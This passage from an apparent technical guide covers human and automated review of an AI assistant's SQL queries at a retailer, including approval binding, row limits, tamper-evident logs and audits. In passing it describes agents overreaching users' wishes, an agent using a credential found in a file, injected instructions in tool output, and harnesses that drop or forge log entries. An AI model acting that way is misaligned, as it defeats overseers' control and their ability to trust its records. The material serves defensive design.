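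A random sample of rows can miss important ones, though. If 10 of the 212 dormant customers hold store credit, five random rows have only about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. The software should pick rows from just before and just after the cut-off date, add any with unusual values, and give a total for known concerns such as store credit. It should leave out names and addresses unless the approver needs them and is allowed to see them.

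An approver who sees which rule held a query knows what to look for. A request held because it deletes customers needs a different check from one held because it emails addresses to another company. Information on how to undo the query helps her judge how bad a mistake would be, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends displaying it in permission prompts. The software should name a backup only if it has confirmed that the backup exists, because false reassurance would be harmful.

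The support for these items is uneven, and none of the studies tested this particular screen.

| Item | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Question | Indirect: Ipeirotis and Zheng found many wrong answers that only a comparison with the question could expose |
| Plain restatement | Mixed: *SQLucid* users did well with one, but Ning and colleagues found no gain in repairs |
| Affected rows | Indirect: Zhong and colleagues link 31 reports to prompts that hid a command's effect |
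| Sample rows | Weak: intermediate results slightly raised accuracy in a test with eight people |
| Rule that held the query | Reasoning only, though seven SQLucid users asked for a score showing which steps to check |
| How to undo it | A recommendation from researchers, without a test |

More information also takes longer to read, and an approver with 20 requests may skip most of it. The retailer could put the query's effect and its plain restatement at the top, and test the layout with planted queries before relying on it.

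Zhong and colleagues propose a more radical change, in which people review the effects of an agent's work before they become permanent. Their file system keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent itself noticed and reversed the damage, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The retailer could similarly run the query on a copy of the database and show the approver which rows disappeared.

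### What an automated reviewer can take over

A second AI model could check each held query before a person sees it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that does this for coding commands. A quick first check answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same information and makes the final decision.

The two checks make different trade-offs between missing dangerous actions and flagging safe ones. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 routine actions by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted.

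| | Routine actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

If the same rates applied to 10,000 of the retailer's queries, ten of them bad, the quick check would flag about 850 harmless queries and miss fewer than one bad one on average. Both checks together would flag about 40 harmless queries and miss about two bad ones. Using the quick check alone would therefore mean reading about 800 extra requests to catch one more bad query, and approval fatigue might cancel that gain. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

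The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removed the text that the agent's tools return because it may contain an attacker's instructions. A reviewer model at the retailer could likewise receive the analyst's question, the SQL and an approved description of the tables, but not the delivery notes or the assistant's explanation. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested, which is further indirect evidence that a reviewer needs the original question.

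Restricting the reviewer model's input can hide where a value in the query came from. If the SQL deletes customer 48113 and the analyst never mentioned that number, the model can't determine whether the assistant found it in an earlier result or made it up, but a person with access to the customer's record can check.

In the classifier mistakes that Anthropic examined, the model usually recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. At the retailer, an analyst might ask the assistant to "tidy up the dormant accounts". A reviewer model could take that as permission to delete them, although she may only have wanted them marked as closed. The system should ask her which she meant.

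A human reviewer won't necessarily catch the queries that a classifier misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let through 116 of 1,053 planted commands, and human testers stopped only 6 of those 116. The testers were also handling every routine prompt, so a reviewer with a shorter queue and better information might catch more. But a reviewer who assumes a query is safe because the classifier passed it might catch fewer.

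The retailer would get the most from an automated reviewer if it could reject held queries but not release them. The reviewer could send a query back to the assistant to try again when the SQL doesn't match the question, for example because the date is wrong or the WHERE clause is missing. Claude Code hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the retailer could set a similar limit so that the assistant doesn't keep trying until something gets through.

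Reviewing the remaining queries takes knowledge that neither model has. An automated reviewer can confirm that the SQL deletes the 212 accounts the analyst described, but the head of customer service has to decide whether the ten customers with store credit should lose their accounts. She is more likely to consider that properly if she hasn't already reviewed dozens of requests that day.

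## How is an approval tied to the query that runs?

The head of customer service approves the deletion in one program, and a log records her name and the time. A different program has the database password and runs the deletion. If that program doesn't check for an approval first, it will run the deletion whether or not she approved it.

A program that read the log couldn't tell from a line such as "deletion approved, 14:11" which SQL the reviewer had read, which database it was for or which rules were in force. If the assistant rewrote the query at 14:12, the line would seem to cover the new version as well. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) add in *Guarded Commits* that AI agents have widened the gap between approving a change and carrying it out. A programmer who approved a software change on GitHub used to hold the login that put the change into effect. Now an agent can hold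 that login while a person reviews the change somewhere else.

### The guarded-commit design

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the program holding the credential refuse to act unless it finds an approval record that matches the pending action. Their examples are merging code, publishing a translation and submitting a text, but the steps also suit the retailer's deletion.

When the run starts, the software that manages it gives it an ID and fixes which version of the approval policy applies. It also records the current end of the ledger, a log where programs can add entries but can't change old ones. The oversight layer then assembles the evidence for the reviewer, such as the question, the SQL and the count of 212. It stores an exact copy of that evidence and records the version of the screen that displays it. When the head of customer service decides, the software adds a ledger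 entry with her decision, her identity, the policy version and a hash of the SQL she approved.

The last step belongs to the commit adapter, which at the retailer would be the gateway. It alone holds the credential for the deletion, and it runs the query only if four conditions hold:

1. The run passed through the kind of approval that the policy requires for the route it took.
2. The decision falls under the policy version and ledger position that the software fixed at the start.
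3. The SQL about to run has the same hash as the SQL in the approval.
4. If the approval rests on an earlier decision or an automatic rule, that decision or rule is valid for the present case.

The first condition matters because an assistant can reach the database by several routes. For example, a retry after an error might skip the approval step that the first attempt went through. The software that runs the steps, not the model, has to record the route.

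Under the second condition, if the retailer tightens its deletion rule while a request is waiting, the old rule still applies to that request. The retailer could avoid this by cancelling all waiting requests whenever it changes the policy.

None of these checks helps if the assistant can get the credential some other way. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found in a file. The retailer must therefore keep any password that grants the DELETE right out of every file the assistant can open. It also has to trust the gateway, the ledger and the software that manages the run, because anyone who controls one of them can defeat the design.

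### A test on recorded decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on 271,035 traces, or records of past work, from three public collections. These cover 33,056 code changes written by AI agents, 236,532 machine translations and 1,447 writing suggestions. The researchers converted each trace into the records that a guarded commit would have produced. Software recovered the reviewed content intact, with a matching hash, from all 252,386 traces that included it. In a separate test, the program that checks approval routes correctly classified all 999 invented workflow plans, accepting the sound ones and rejecting those in which the approval was missing, of the wrong kind or absent from some routes.

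These results show that the bookkeeping is feasible, but not that the design stops bad actions, because no action ran and nobody tried to get around the adapter. The collections contain no SQL and no proof of the reviewers' credentials, and the researchers didn't compare the design with an approval system already in use. The case for using the design at the retailer therefore rests on its logic. Even a perfect match proves only that somebody with the right role approved this exact query, and reviewers often approve bad queries.

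### What the hash has to cover

A hash of the SQL text alone is too narrow to tie an approval to a query, because the same text can do different things depending on the parameter values, the database and the login used.

| Covered by the hash | What could happen if the hash left it out |
|---|---|
| SQL text | The assistant drops the WHERE line after approval |
| Parameter values | `last_used < $1` runs with a date in 2025 instead of 2019 |
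| Target database | An approval for the test copy releases a deletion on the live data |
| Login | The name "customers" leads to a different table, or the login can see different rows |

The gateway should calculate the hash from what it is about to send, before it adds its own comment with the correlation ID. Any edit, even an added space, then changes the hash and requires a new approval. This will sometimes annoy people, but the alternative is to let software determine which edits are harmless.

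Each approval should also work only once. Repeating the dormant-account deletion would do little, because the accounts are already gone. But if the analyst had asked the assistant to add £10 of store credit to 212 accounts, a second run would credit every customer twice. This can happen by accident if the connection drops just after the database makes the change and the gateway, having received no confirmation, runs the query again. To prevent this, the gateway can write the approval's ID to a table in the same transaction as the change, so that the database keeps both or neither. After reconnecting, the gateway checks for the ID and retries only if it is missing. The assistant's login must not have permission to change that table.

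Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found by measurement that approvals had to cover the exact content and be usable only once. EU law already applies the same two principles to online payments. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018), the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment is specific to both. The payment provider may accept the code only once, and changing the amount or the payee invalidates it.

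An approver may want to change the query herself. For example, the head of customer service might add a condition that spares the ten dormant customers with store credit. The guarded-commit design allows this by storing hashes of the original query, the edit and the result, and the adapter will run only the result. At the retailer, the gateway would also have to count the rows again and show her the new total of 202. The database administrator would have to approve again too, because his approval contains the old hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design doesn't cover approvals by several people, so the retailer has to add its own rule that both approvals must contain the same hash.

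### When the data change and the query doesn't

At 14:02 the gateway counts 212 dormant accounts, and by 14:11 both approvers have agreed to delete them. At 14:15 a faulty import from the loyalty-card system overwrites the last-used date of 47,788 active customers with 1 January 1970, which some programs fill in when a date is missing. At 14:20 the gateway is ready to run the deletion. The query's text, database and login haven't changed, so the hash matches, but the query would now delete 48,000 accounts.

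The hash can't detect this because it covers the instruction and not the data. The gateway can, if the approval also includes a ceiling on affected rows. It runs the deletion inside a transaction and looks at the number of rows before making the change final:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE last_used < '2019-01-01';   -- database reports 48,000 rows
ROLLBACK;                         -- the approval allows 212
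```

If the database had reported 212 rows or fewer, the gateway would have sent COMMIT instead. The ceiling can be exactly 212 here. Real last-used dates only move forward, so a dormant customer may log in and leave the group, but nobody can join it. Even a count of 213 would therefore be a sign of trouble. A query with a moving cut-off, such as accounts unused for the past seven years, would need some margin.

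Repeating the count just before the deletion would be simpler and would have caught this import, but it would miss an import that finished between the count and the deletion. By default, a PostgreSQL query reads the data that other programs had committed before it began, so two queries can read different data even within the same transaction.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often this gap leads to unsafe writes. They ran 16 kinds of operation on PostgreSQL, such as deleting a file's record or granting someone a role, while another program changed the data. When they forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of all decisions ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, the figure was at most 0.2%, because the gap lasted only a moment. For the retailer, the gap between the last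 check and the deletion would be 18 minutes unless the gateway counted again at 14:20, which would make it just as short as in the study.

The researchers also compared ways of closing the gap. One was to refuse the write whenever the row's version number had changed. This prevented the unsafe writes, but it also blocked the action in 80% of the cases where the change was harmless. Putting the necessary conditions into the write statement itself resulted in no unsafe writes and no needless refusals, but only for conditions the researchers had declared. All five hazards they deliberately left out got through, including an approval that expired after the check. The retailer therefore has to think of each condition in advance, and a row ceiling is useful partly because it catches many errors that nobody predicted.

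A ceiling doesn't catch a case where the customers change but the total stays the same. The gateway can prevent this by storing the 212 customer numbers with the approval and adding them to the query as a further condition. The deletion then affects only customers who are on the approved list and still count as dormant. The approvers have to see and approve this longer query because it has a different hash.

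The ceiling also has to cover other tables, such as the one holding the 900 returns that are deleted along with the customers. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this called EffectMatch, which runs a change in an open transaction, records every write to a prepared set of tables, and compares the tables, operations and row counts with those in the approval. It rolls the change back if any of these differ.

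In one test on three database tasks, the researchers left the SQL unchanged but added triggers, which are programs that the database runs when data change. The triggers added a row, removed one or altered a value. A rule that inspected only the SQL accepted all 27 faulty runs. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and completed the nine fault-free runs. To catch the altered values, EffectMatch had to compare the data before and after the change, because the number of writes can be correct even when a value is wrong.

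The test was small, with only three tasks and faults chosen by the researchers. EffectMatch also locks the prepared tables until it has finished, so other users may have to wait, and it will not start if it finds an unregistered database function. It would therefore suit an occasional deletion at the retailer better than a busy stream of orders.

A rollback can't undo effects outside the database, so *Cordon* (2026), another design for AI agents, delays those effects until the system has accepted the change. If closing an account triggers a farewell email, the retailer should queue the emails and send them only after COMMIT. Otherwise, 48,000 customers could get the email even though the deletion was rolled back.

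After the rollback, the gateway should tell the assistant exactly why it stopped the query. In a further experiment, Zheng and colleagues told small language models that the system had blocked their action, in cases where no retry was safe. Models that received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data retried 48.2% of the time. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value. A message such as "Limit 212 rows, found 48,000" is therefore better than "query failed", although the gateway must refuse the retry in either case.

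### Deadlines and unanswered requests

A held query needs two time limits, one on the wait for a reviewer and one on the time between approval and when the query runs.

If nobody answers within the first time limit and any deputy also fails to respond, the gateway should refuse the query. The lecture from UT Austin states as a rule that nobody may treat a reviewer's unavailability as implied permission. It also recommends that the refusal include the reason, the current state of the data and a new proposal ready for review. The analyst could then resubmit the deletion on Monday without explaining it to the assistant again.

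The second limit exists because an approval can go out of date without a hash or row ceiling detecting it. *Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes between whether an action is acceptable when someone checks it and whether the approval is still valid when the action happens. If a lawyer at the retailer asked at 14:30 for all customer records to be kept because of a court case, an approval from that morning would still match the query and the 212 rows.

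In UT Austin's sample code, which is a teaching example, an approval lasts 15 minutes, but no experiment supports that figure. A short limit works when the query runs right after the click. If the database administrator wants to wait until 2 a.m., when few people use the database, the approval could instead be valid from 2:00 to 2:30. The retailer depends more on the ceiling as the wait gets longer.

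The gateway has to check that the approval has not expired or been withdrawn when the query runs. In Zheng and colleagues' forced tests, a system that checked permission with a separate service and then wrote to the database made unsafe writes in 9.1% of decisions, because the permission was withdrawn between the two steps. Keeping the approval's status in the same database lets the gateway lock that entry and check it in the same transaction as the deletion.

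### Reusing an approval for a recurring query

Single-use approvals are inconvenient for repeated work, such as sending the marketing team's Friday mailing list to the printer. The EU payment rules offer a model. A payer must authenticate when setting up, changing or first starting a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. The provider may skip authentication for the later payments.

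Bindschaedler and colleagues set stricter conditions for reusing an approval. The policy version must be the same, the relevant circumstances must match exactly once the software has removed formatting differences, and the original reviewer must still have the authority to approve. The software then writes a new approval record that points to the original decision. A reused approval can't be the basis for another one, so every record points directly to a reviewer's actual decision.

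In their traces, exact matching would have skipped 0.9% of the code reviews, 16.8% of the translation reviews and 72.0% of the decisions on writing suggestions. But in about 38% of the skipped writing decisions, the person had decided differently from the earlier case. An automatic rule for short, low-risk translations conflicted with the person's decision in roughly 63% of the cases it added. A writer may reasonably accept a suggestion one day and reject it the next, so not all of these conflicts are errors. But they show that matching inputs are a poor basis for reusing a decision that depends on something the software doesn't record.

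The Friday mailing list would fail an exact match because its customers change each week, so it needs a standing approval with its own limits. The marketing director could authorise this SQL, these columns and this printer for three months, with at most 60,000 customers per list. The gateway would still write a new approval entry each Friday, and a new column or a different printer would need a new decision. The dormant-account deletion shouldn't qualify for a standing approval, because it is a single task and nobody can say in advance which accounts a later run would remove.

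### Emergency access

Sometimes refusing a query does more harm than running it. For example, a fault at the retailer might show customers each other's addresses on the order page one Saturday night. An engineer could fix it by correcting 5,000 rows, but neither approver answers the phone.

Emergency access of this kind is often called "break-glass" access. UT Austin requires it to include a stronger identity check, fuller logging and a review afterwards. At the retailer, the engineer could sign in again with a security key, type a reason and receive the necessary rights for one hour. The system would alert the approvers at once, and one of them would review every query on Monday. The engineer should still set the row ceiling before she starts, because people working in a hurry at night are more likely to leave out a WHERE clause.

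Only a person should be able to declare an emergency, because text planted in a delivery note might cause the assistant to declare one. The retailer should allow emergency exports of customer data in fewer situations than emergency repairs, because later review can't undo a disclosure. If staff use the emergency route every week, the ordinary approval process is probably too slow.

### Keeping the requester and the approver apart

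To prevent people from approving their own requests, the gateway should compare the requester's identity with the approver's, taking both from the company's sign-in. Anyone who shaped the query counts as a requester, so if the database administrator rewrites the SQL, somebody else has to check it. The service accounts of the assistant and any other agent must never count as approvers.

Some products make it easy to ask the wrong person for approval. AWS says the built-in confirmation for its Bedrock agents suits applications whose user is also the approver. For the deletion, the retailer would need to send the request to someone else, which AWS supports through a separate workflow service.

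Someone who controls the approval software could also invent an approval in another person's name. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft and not an adopted internet standard, would have the approver sign the exact action with a cryptographic key that only she holds. Other people could then verify her signature without access to the retailer's systems. The signature doesn't prove that the screen showed her the right query, though, so the retailer would still need the stored copy of the evidence.

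### What the approval entry must hold

The approval entry expands the short "decided" entry in the query record. For the deletion that the gateway stopped, it could look like this, with invented details:

```text
APPROVAL   A-20261006-0007    query ID  R-20261006-0131-2
(times are local, 6 October 2026)

  requested by       staff-0417, analyst
  rule and policy    delete-02, policy version 17
  approved content   hash 9c41...e7, covering the SQL,
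                     parameters, database and login
  evidence shown     hash 52b0...1d, approval screen version 8
  permitted effect   customers: delete at most 212
                     returns:   delete at most 900
                     all other tables: no change
  reviewers told     14:02:40
  decisions          staff-0102, head of customer service:
                       approved 14:09:31
                     staff-0245, database administrator:
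                       approved 14:11:05
  basis              new decisions by both reviewers
  escalation         none
  expires            14:26:05
  permitted uses     1

USED       14:20:44    written by: gateway
  checks             hash, policy, identities, expiry: passed
  outcome            rolled back; 48,000 customers, limit 212
```

The gateway adds the "used" part later as a separate entry. The failed run still counts as the one permitted use. EffectMatch likewise marks an approval as used before the change begins, so a crash or rollback can't make it available again. If the analyst still wants the deletion, the approvers will receive a new request with a count of 48,000, and they can ask why the count has risen.

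AWS recommends logging, among other things, when the reviewers received the request and when they answered it. These times show how long the query waited, and an approval two seconds after the notification suggests that nobody read the SQL. AWS also advises storing the evidence before notifying the reviewer. If the software saved it afterwards, the stored count could differ from the one the reviewer saw.

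A rejection needs a log entry with the same fields as an approval, plus the reviewer's reason. Otherwise, the assistant could submit the same deletion to a different approver, who wouldn't know that a colleague had already refused it.

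## Can the log be trusted, and who reads it?

After the stopped deletion, the retailer's log shows an approval for at most 212 customers and an outcome of 48,000. An administrator who could edit the log might change 212 to 48,000, making it look as if the two approvers had accepted the larger deletion. The retailer therefore has to protect existing entries from changes and make sure none are missing. It also needs people to read the log.

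### Storage the assistant can't change

If the assistant can run commands on the machine that holds the log, it can delete the log, whether by mistake or because of an injected instruction. Jing's test system kept the log, the policy file and the program that applies the policy where the agent could not write. The retailer's application and gateway could send their entries to a separate log server, using logins that can only add entries, and the assistant would have no login there.

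Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. For logs that a company needs for compliance, AWS recommends Object Lock in compliance mode, a file storage setting that makes stored files immutable. But somebody still administers the storage, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run by the organisation it covers doesn't remove the need to trust that organisation. A customer who suspects the retailer itself would want evidence that the retailer couldn't have rewritten.

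### A hash chain in three entries

A hash chain makes changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents from a separate machine, each entry contains a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and its own hash. The software calculates an entry's own hash from its number, its content and the previous hash. Here is a simplified chain for the deletion, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

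```text
no.   previous   content                             own hash
1     0000       deletion proposed                   3a7f
2     3a7f       approved, at most 212 customers     91c4
3     91c4       rolled back, 48,000 customers       e05b
```

Suppose an intruder changes 212 to 48,000 in entry 2. The altered entry now has a different hash, say 6d28, which doesn't match the stored 91c4. If the intruder replaces the stored hash with 6d28, it no longer matches entry 3, which still lists 91c4 as the previous hash. To hide the change, the intruder has to rewrite entry 3 and every later entry.

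An intruder who controls the log server can do that, and can also cut off the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' genetic designs for biological risks, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Without entry 3, the retailer's log would look like a shorter, intact log.

The retailer can catch this by keeping a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as with its outside auditor. If the auditor holds "3 entries, e05b", neither a rewritten log nor a shortened one will match. The retailer has to send these copies often, because an intruder can still rewrite anything added since the last one, which could be up to an hour of entries if copies are sent hourly. The retailer can also calculate the hashes with a secret key, so that someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key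 can't produce valid replacements.

Sequence numbers help identify the damage. The checking program in *aiAuthZ* distinguishes a missing number from a broken link and from altered content. If the retailer's application numbers its entries before sending them, a gap also reveals an entry that was lost on the way to the log server.

Checking a plain chain means recalculating it from the start. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree of hashes that lets an auditor check that one entry is still present, or that today's log is consistent with an earlier version, without reading the whole log. For a million entries, a check needs roughly 20 hashes. The paper reports rates of more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 checks a second. The retailer's 10,000 queries a month produce about 40,000 entries, so a plain chain is enough if somebody runs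 the check.

An unalterable log can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. *aiAuthZ* avoids this conflict by calculating each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the sensitive text rather than the text itself. The retailer could then erase an old question or query and keep the fingerprint, and the chain would still pass its check. The erasure gets its own entry in the chain.

### Entries that nobody wrote

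A hash chain protects only the events that the software adds to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the agent's tools and writes its log. They made the harness omit one of the model's replies from the log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The harness's hash chain passed its check in all 28. They also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs with one model. For example, if the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

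Careful reading is an unreliable way to find such gaps. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, panels of three people detected 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered logs. One AI model detected 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%.

Checking the harness's log against a second log gave far better results. The test environment kept its own record of the messages between the harness and the model, outside the harness's control. Comparing the two records caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The researchers made the alterations themselves and tested only coding tasks, so these rates may not hold for database queries.

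*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that a second record is necessary. If the retailer's assistant made one unapproved deletion in October and left it out of its log, the log would be the same as if it had made no unapproved deletions. Its hashes and signatures would be valid either way, so nobody could tell from that log alone whether the deletion happened.

The retailer already compares the database's own log with the gateway's. How independent that check is depends on who runs the two systems. An administrator who controls both logs can remove the record of a deletion from each.

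### Entries lost by accident

Jing measured how many entries disappeared when several programs wrote to one unprotected log file at the same time.

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Such losses can occur when two programs find the end of the file at the same moment and write to the same place. The test also left 12 partly written lines. The software that read the log skipped damaged lines without warning, so an investigator wouldn't have known anything was missing.

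Jing fixed the problem with a lock that lets only one program write at a time. Each program also had to write each entry in a single operation and wait until the disk had saved it. With up to eight programs, no entries were lost, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. That delay is unlikely to matter for an assistant that takes seconds to answer a question.

These figures come from one log format on one computer, and a database or a dedicated log service may lose no entries. Jing's system kept a complete log when it handled one action at a time, so a test with a single user would have missed the fault. The retailer could test its own log by having eight programs write 1,000 numbered entries each at the same time, then checking that all 8,000 arrive. A hash chain also needs a single program to order the entries, because otherwise two entries could link to the same predecessor.

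### Refusing queries when the log is down

The gateway should write the "proposed" entry and wait for the log server to confirm it before running the query. If it ran the query first and the log server then failed, the retailer could lose 212 customer records with no entry for the request in that log. A gateway that fails closed refuses the query if the log server doesn't confirm the entry.

HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and keys for other software. HashiCorp's *Audit Devices* explains that Vault completes a request only after at least one of its logs has recorded the request, because ignoring a blocked log "opens an avenue for attack". An intruder could, for example, fill the log's disk and then read passwords unobserved. But if Vault has only one log and that log is blocked, Vault stops answering all requests.

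The SQL Server database lets each customer choose what happens when the audit log fails. Microsoft's *Create a Server Audit and Server Audit Specification* describes the options to keep the server running or shut it down, and Microsoft's *CREATE SERVER AUDIT (Transact-SQL)* describes a third option between these.

| Setting | When the log fails | Effect if the retailer used it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue (the default) | The database keeps working without audit records | A deletion could run unrecorded |
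| Fail operation | Only actions that need an audit entry fail | The assistant stops, but website orders continue if the retailer doesn't audit them |
| Shut down | The whole database server stops | The website stops taking orders too |

A US defence configuration guide, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024), calls for an immediate shutdown if logging fails, unless the need to keep the system available outweighs the need for a complete log. It leaves that decision to the application's owner and requires enough logging capacity to make shutdowns very rare. The retailer has an easier choice because its gateway can refuse the assistant's queries while the database keeps serving the website. Customers could still place orders while analysts waited for their figures.

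A second log server reduces the waiting if the gateway needs only one of the two to be working. A server that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, but two such servers that fail independently are both down for only about half a minute a year. The benefit is much smaller if the servers share a power supply or network. After an outage, the retailer also has to combine the two logs, because some entries will be in only one of them.

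Failing closed isn't enough if the log breaks while a query is running, because the gateway may already have made the deletion permanent. The gateway should save the "executed" entry on its own disk, send it when the log server recovers, and refuse new queries until then.

The retailer should test this by making the log unwritable and checking that the gateway refuses the next query. Jing's system was supposed to fail closed, but it did so in only 87.5% of tests with deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file or an unwritable log.

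### Who may read the log

The log shows what employees asked and contains personal data from their queries. Protecting the log against changes doesn't keep this information private. Sterling's append-only design, for example, doesn't address confidentiality.

Most readers need only part of the log. The retailer's security team can do its daily monitoring with a masked copy. The head of customer service needs the approvals and errors that concern her tables. Only a few investigators should be able to see full questions and SQL, and only for a named case. AWS recommends giving authorised teams defined ways to search the log, with saved searches for common tasks. For example, a saved search for "all deletions this week" gives a manager that list without letting her browse her colleagues' questions.

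People who run the database shouldn't also run the log, because they could hide their own mistakes. An employee under investigation also shouldn't be able to see which of her queries the investigators have opened.

The retailer should also log each search of the query log, with the reader's name, the search terms and the case number. Otherwise, an investigator could find a customer's address in an old query without querying the customer table, and there would be no record that he had seen it. These entries should go in a separate log that investigators can't change. Somebody has to read that second log, but it will be short, so the retailer's data protection officer could read all of it once a month.

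### Alerts on single events

Some events are serious enough that one occurrence should alert a person immediately:

- a query under the assistant's login without a valid correlation ID
- a broken link or a missing number in the hash chain
- a change to the approval rules or the logging settings
- the use of emergency access
- a period of silence when the log should be receiving entries

To detect silence, the gateway can write a test entry every five minutes, so that a quiet Sunday doesn't look like a failed log.

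Hospitals often monitor the records of well-known patients. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) cites the case of hospital employees who improperly opened Britney Spears's medical record in 2008. This monitoring protects celebrities, but not an ordinary patient whose neighbour works at the hospital. An alert on every search for a named person would cover ordinary patients too, but it would send the security team too many alerts about legitimate searches.

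### Random samples of unreviewed queries

An alert can't catch an error that nobody has described in advance, such as a missing DISTINCT. To find out how common such errors are, the retailer has to check some of the queries that ran without review. Software should choose them at random, because people tend to pick queries that look interesting.

Suppose a specialist checks 300 random queries and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because she might have been lucky. If a share *p* of all queries is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The usual upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

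```text
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its unreviewed queries are wrong. As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of queries checked gives almost the same figure.

Of the 9,800 queries that run without review each month, 1% is still 98. The specialist can also learn very little about rare disasters from the sample. If one of the 9,800 queries exposed the whole customer table, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including it. To show that fewer than one query in 10,000 is disastrous, the specialist would have to check 30,000 queries, as many as the assistant writes in three months, without finding a disaster. The retailer has to prevent disasters with permissions, row limits and approvals, and use samples to measure common errors.

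The calculation also assumes that the specialist notices every error. If she catches half, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. She should therefore compare each query carefully with the original question, which takes 25 hours for 300 queries at five minutes each.

Three errors would give an estimated error rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 20 to 280 wrong queries a month. A change from three errors in one month to five in the next could easily be due to chance.

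Sampling risky queries separately gives better information for the same work. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 queries list customers by name. A random sample of 300 would include only about 24 of them, and finding no errors in those 24 would show only that the error rate for such queries is below about 12%. If the specialist instead checked 150 of these queries and 150 others, finding no errors would show that the rate in each group is below about 2%.

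### Investigating a complaint

A complaint gives the investigator a specific question, such as who saw a customer's address in October. Before searching, she should check the log's hash chain against the auditor's copy. She can then trace each relevant query by its correlation ID.

Investigating some complaints means testing a claim the company has made, such as that a person approves every deletion. Zhao recommends specifying four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. The retailer's claim might become "In October, two people approved every deletion from the customer table before it ran, as policy version 17 requires." The investigator would need the database's log of deletions and the gateway's log of approvals.

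One deletion without an approval contradicts this claim if the approval log is complete. Supporting the claim takes more work, because the investigator has to account for every deletion in the database's log. If a storage fault destroyed an hour of approval entries, she can't tell whether somebody approved a deletion made in that hour, so that deletion neither supports nor contradicts the claim. She should report the lost entries as a separate fault and not accuse the analyst of an unauthorised deletion. Zhao developed the method on an invented case about emails and hasn't tested it on real records.

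### Looking for the reason in the data

Fabbri and LeFevre looked for a way to explain, without asking employees, why each one had opened a patient's record. They reasoned that the hospital's database often already contains the explanation. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave on Monday, the appointment table explains why he opened her record that day.

Their software expresses each kind of reason as an SQL query, called an explanation template, that connects the patient to the employee through other tables. A similar template for the retailer's support staff could be:

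```sql
SELECT l.query_id
FROM lookups l
JOIN tickets t ON t.customer_id = l.customer_id
WHERE t.assigned_to = l.staff_id
  AND t.opened_at <= l.looked_up_at;
```

This finds every lookup where the employee had already received a support ticket from that customer. A reviewer could then focus on the lookups that no template explains.

The researchers tested the method on one week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. Appointments, visits, documents and earlier accesses by the same employee explained about 90% of all accesses. But most accesses were repeats, which the software counted as explained because the employee had opened the record before. Appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of employees' first accesses to a patient's record.

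One reason was that appointments usually name the doctor but not the nurses who work with her. The researchers therefore used software to group employees who often opened the same patients' records, and treated a patient's appointment with one employee as a possible reason for others in the group to open that patient's record. With these groups added, the method explained over 94% of accesses on the last day of the week.

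Many of the remaining 6% of accesses came from groups such as the nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. The data didn't show which patients had needed their help, so the 6% doesn't measure misuse. If 6% of the whole week's accesses were unexplained, that would be about 270,000, far too many for people to investigate one by one.

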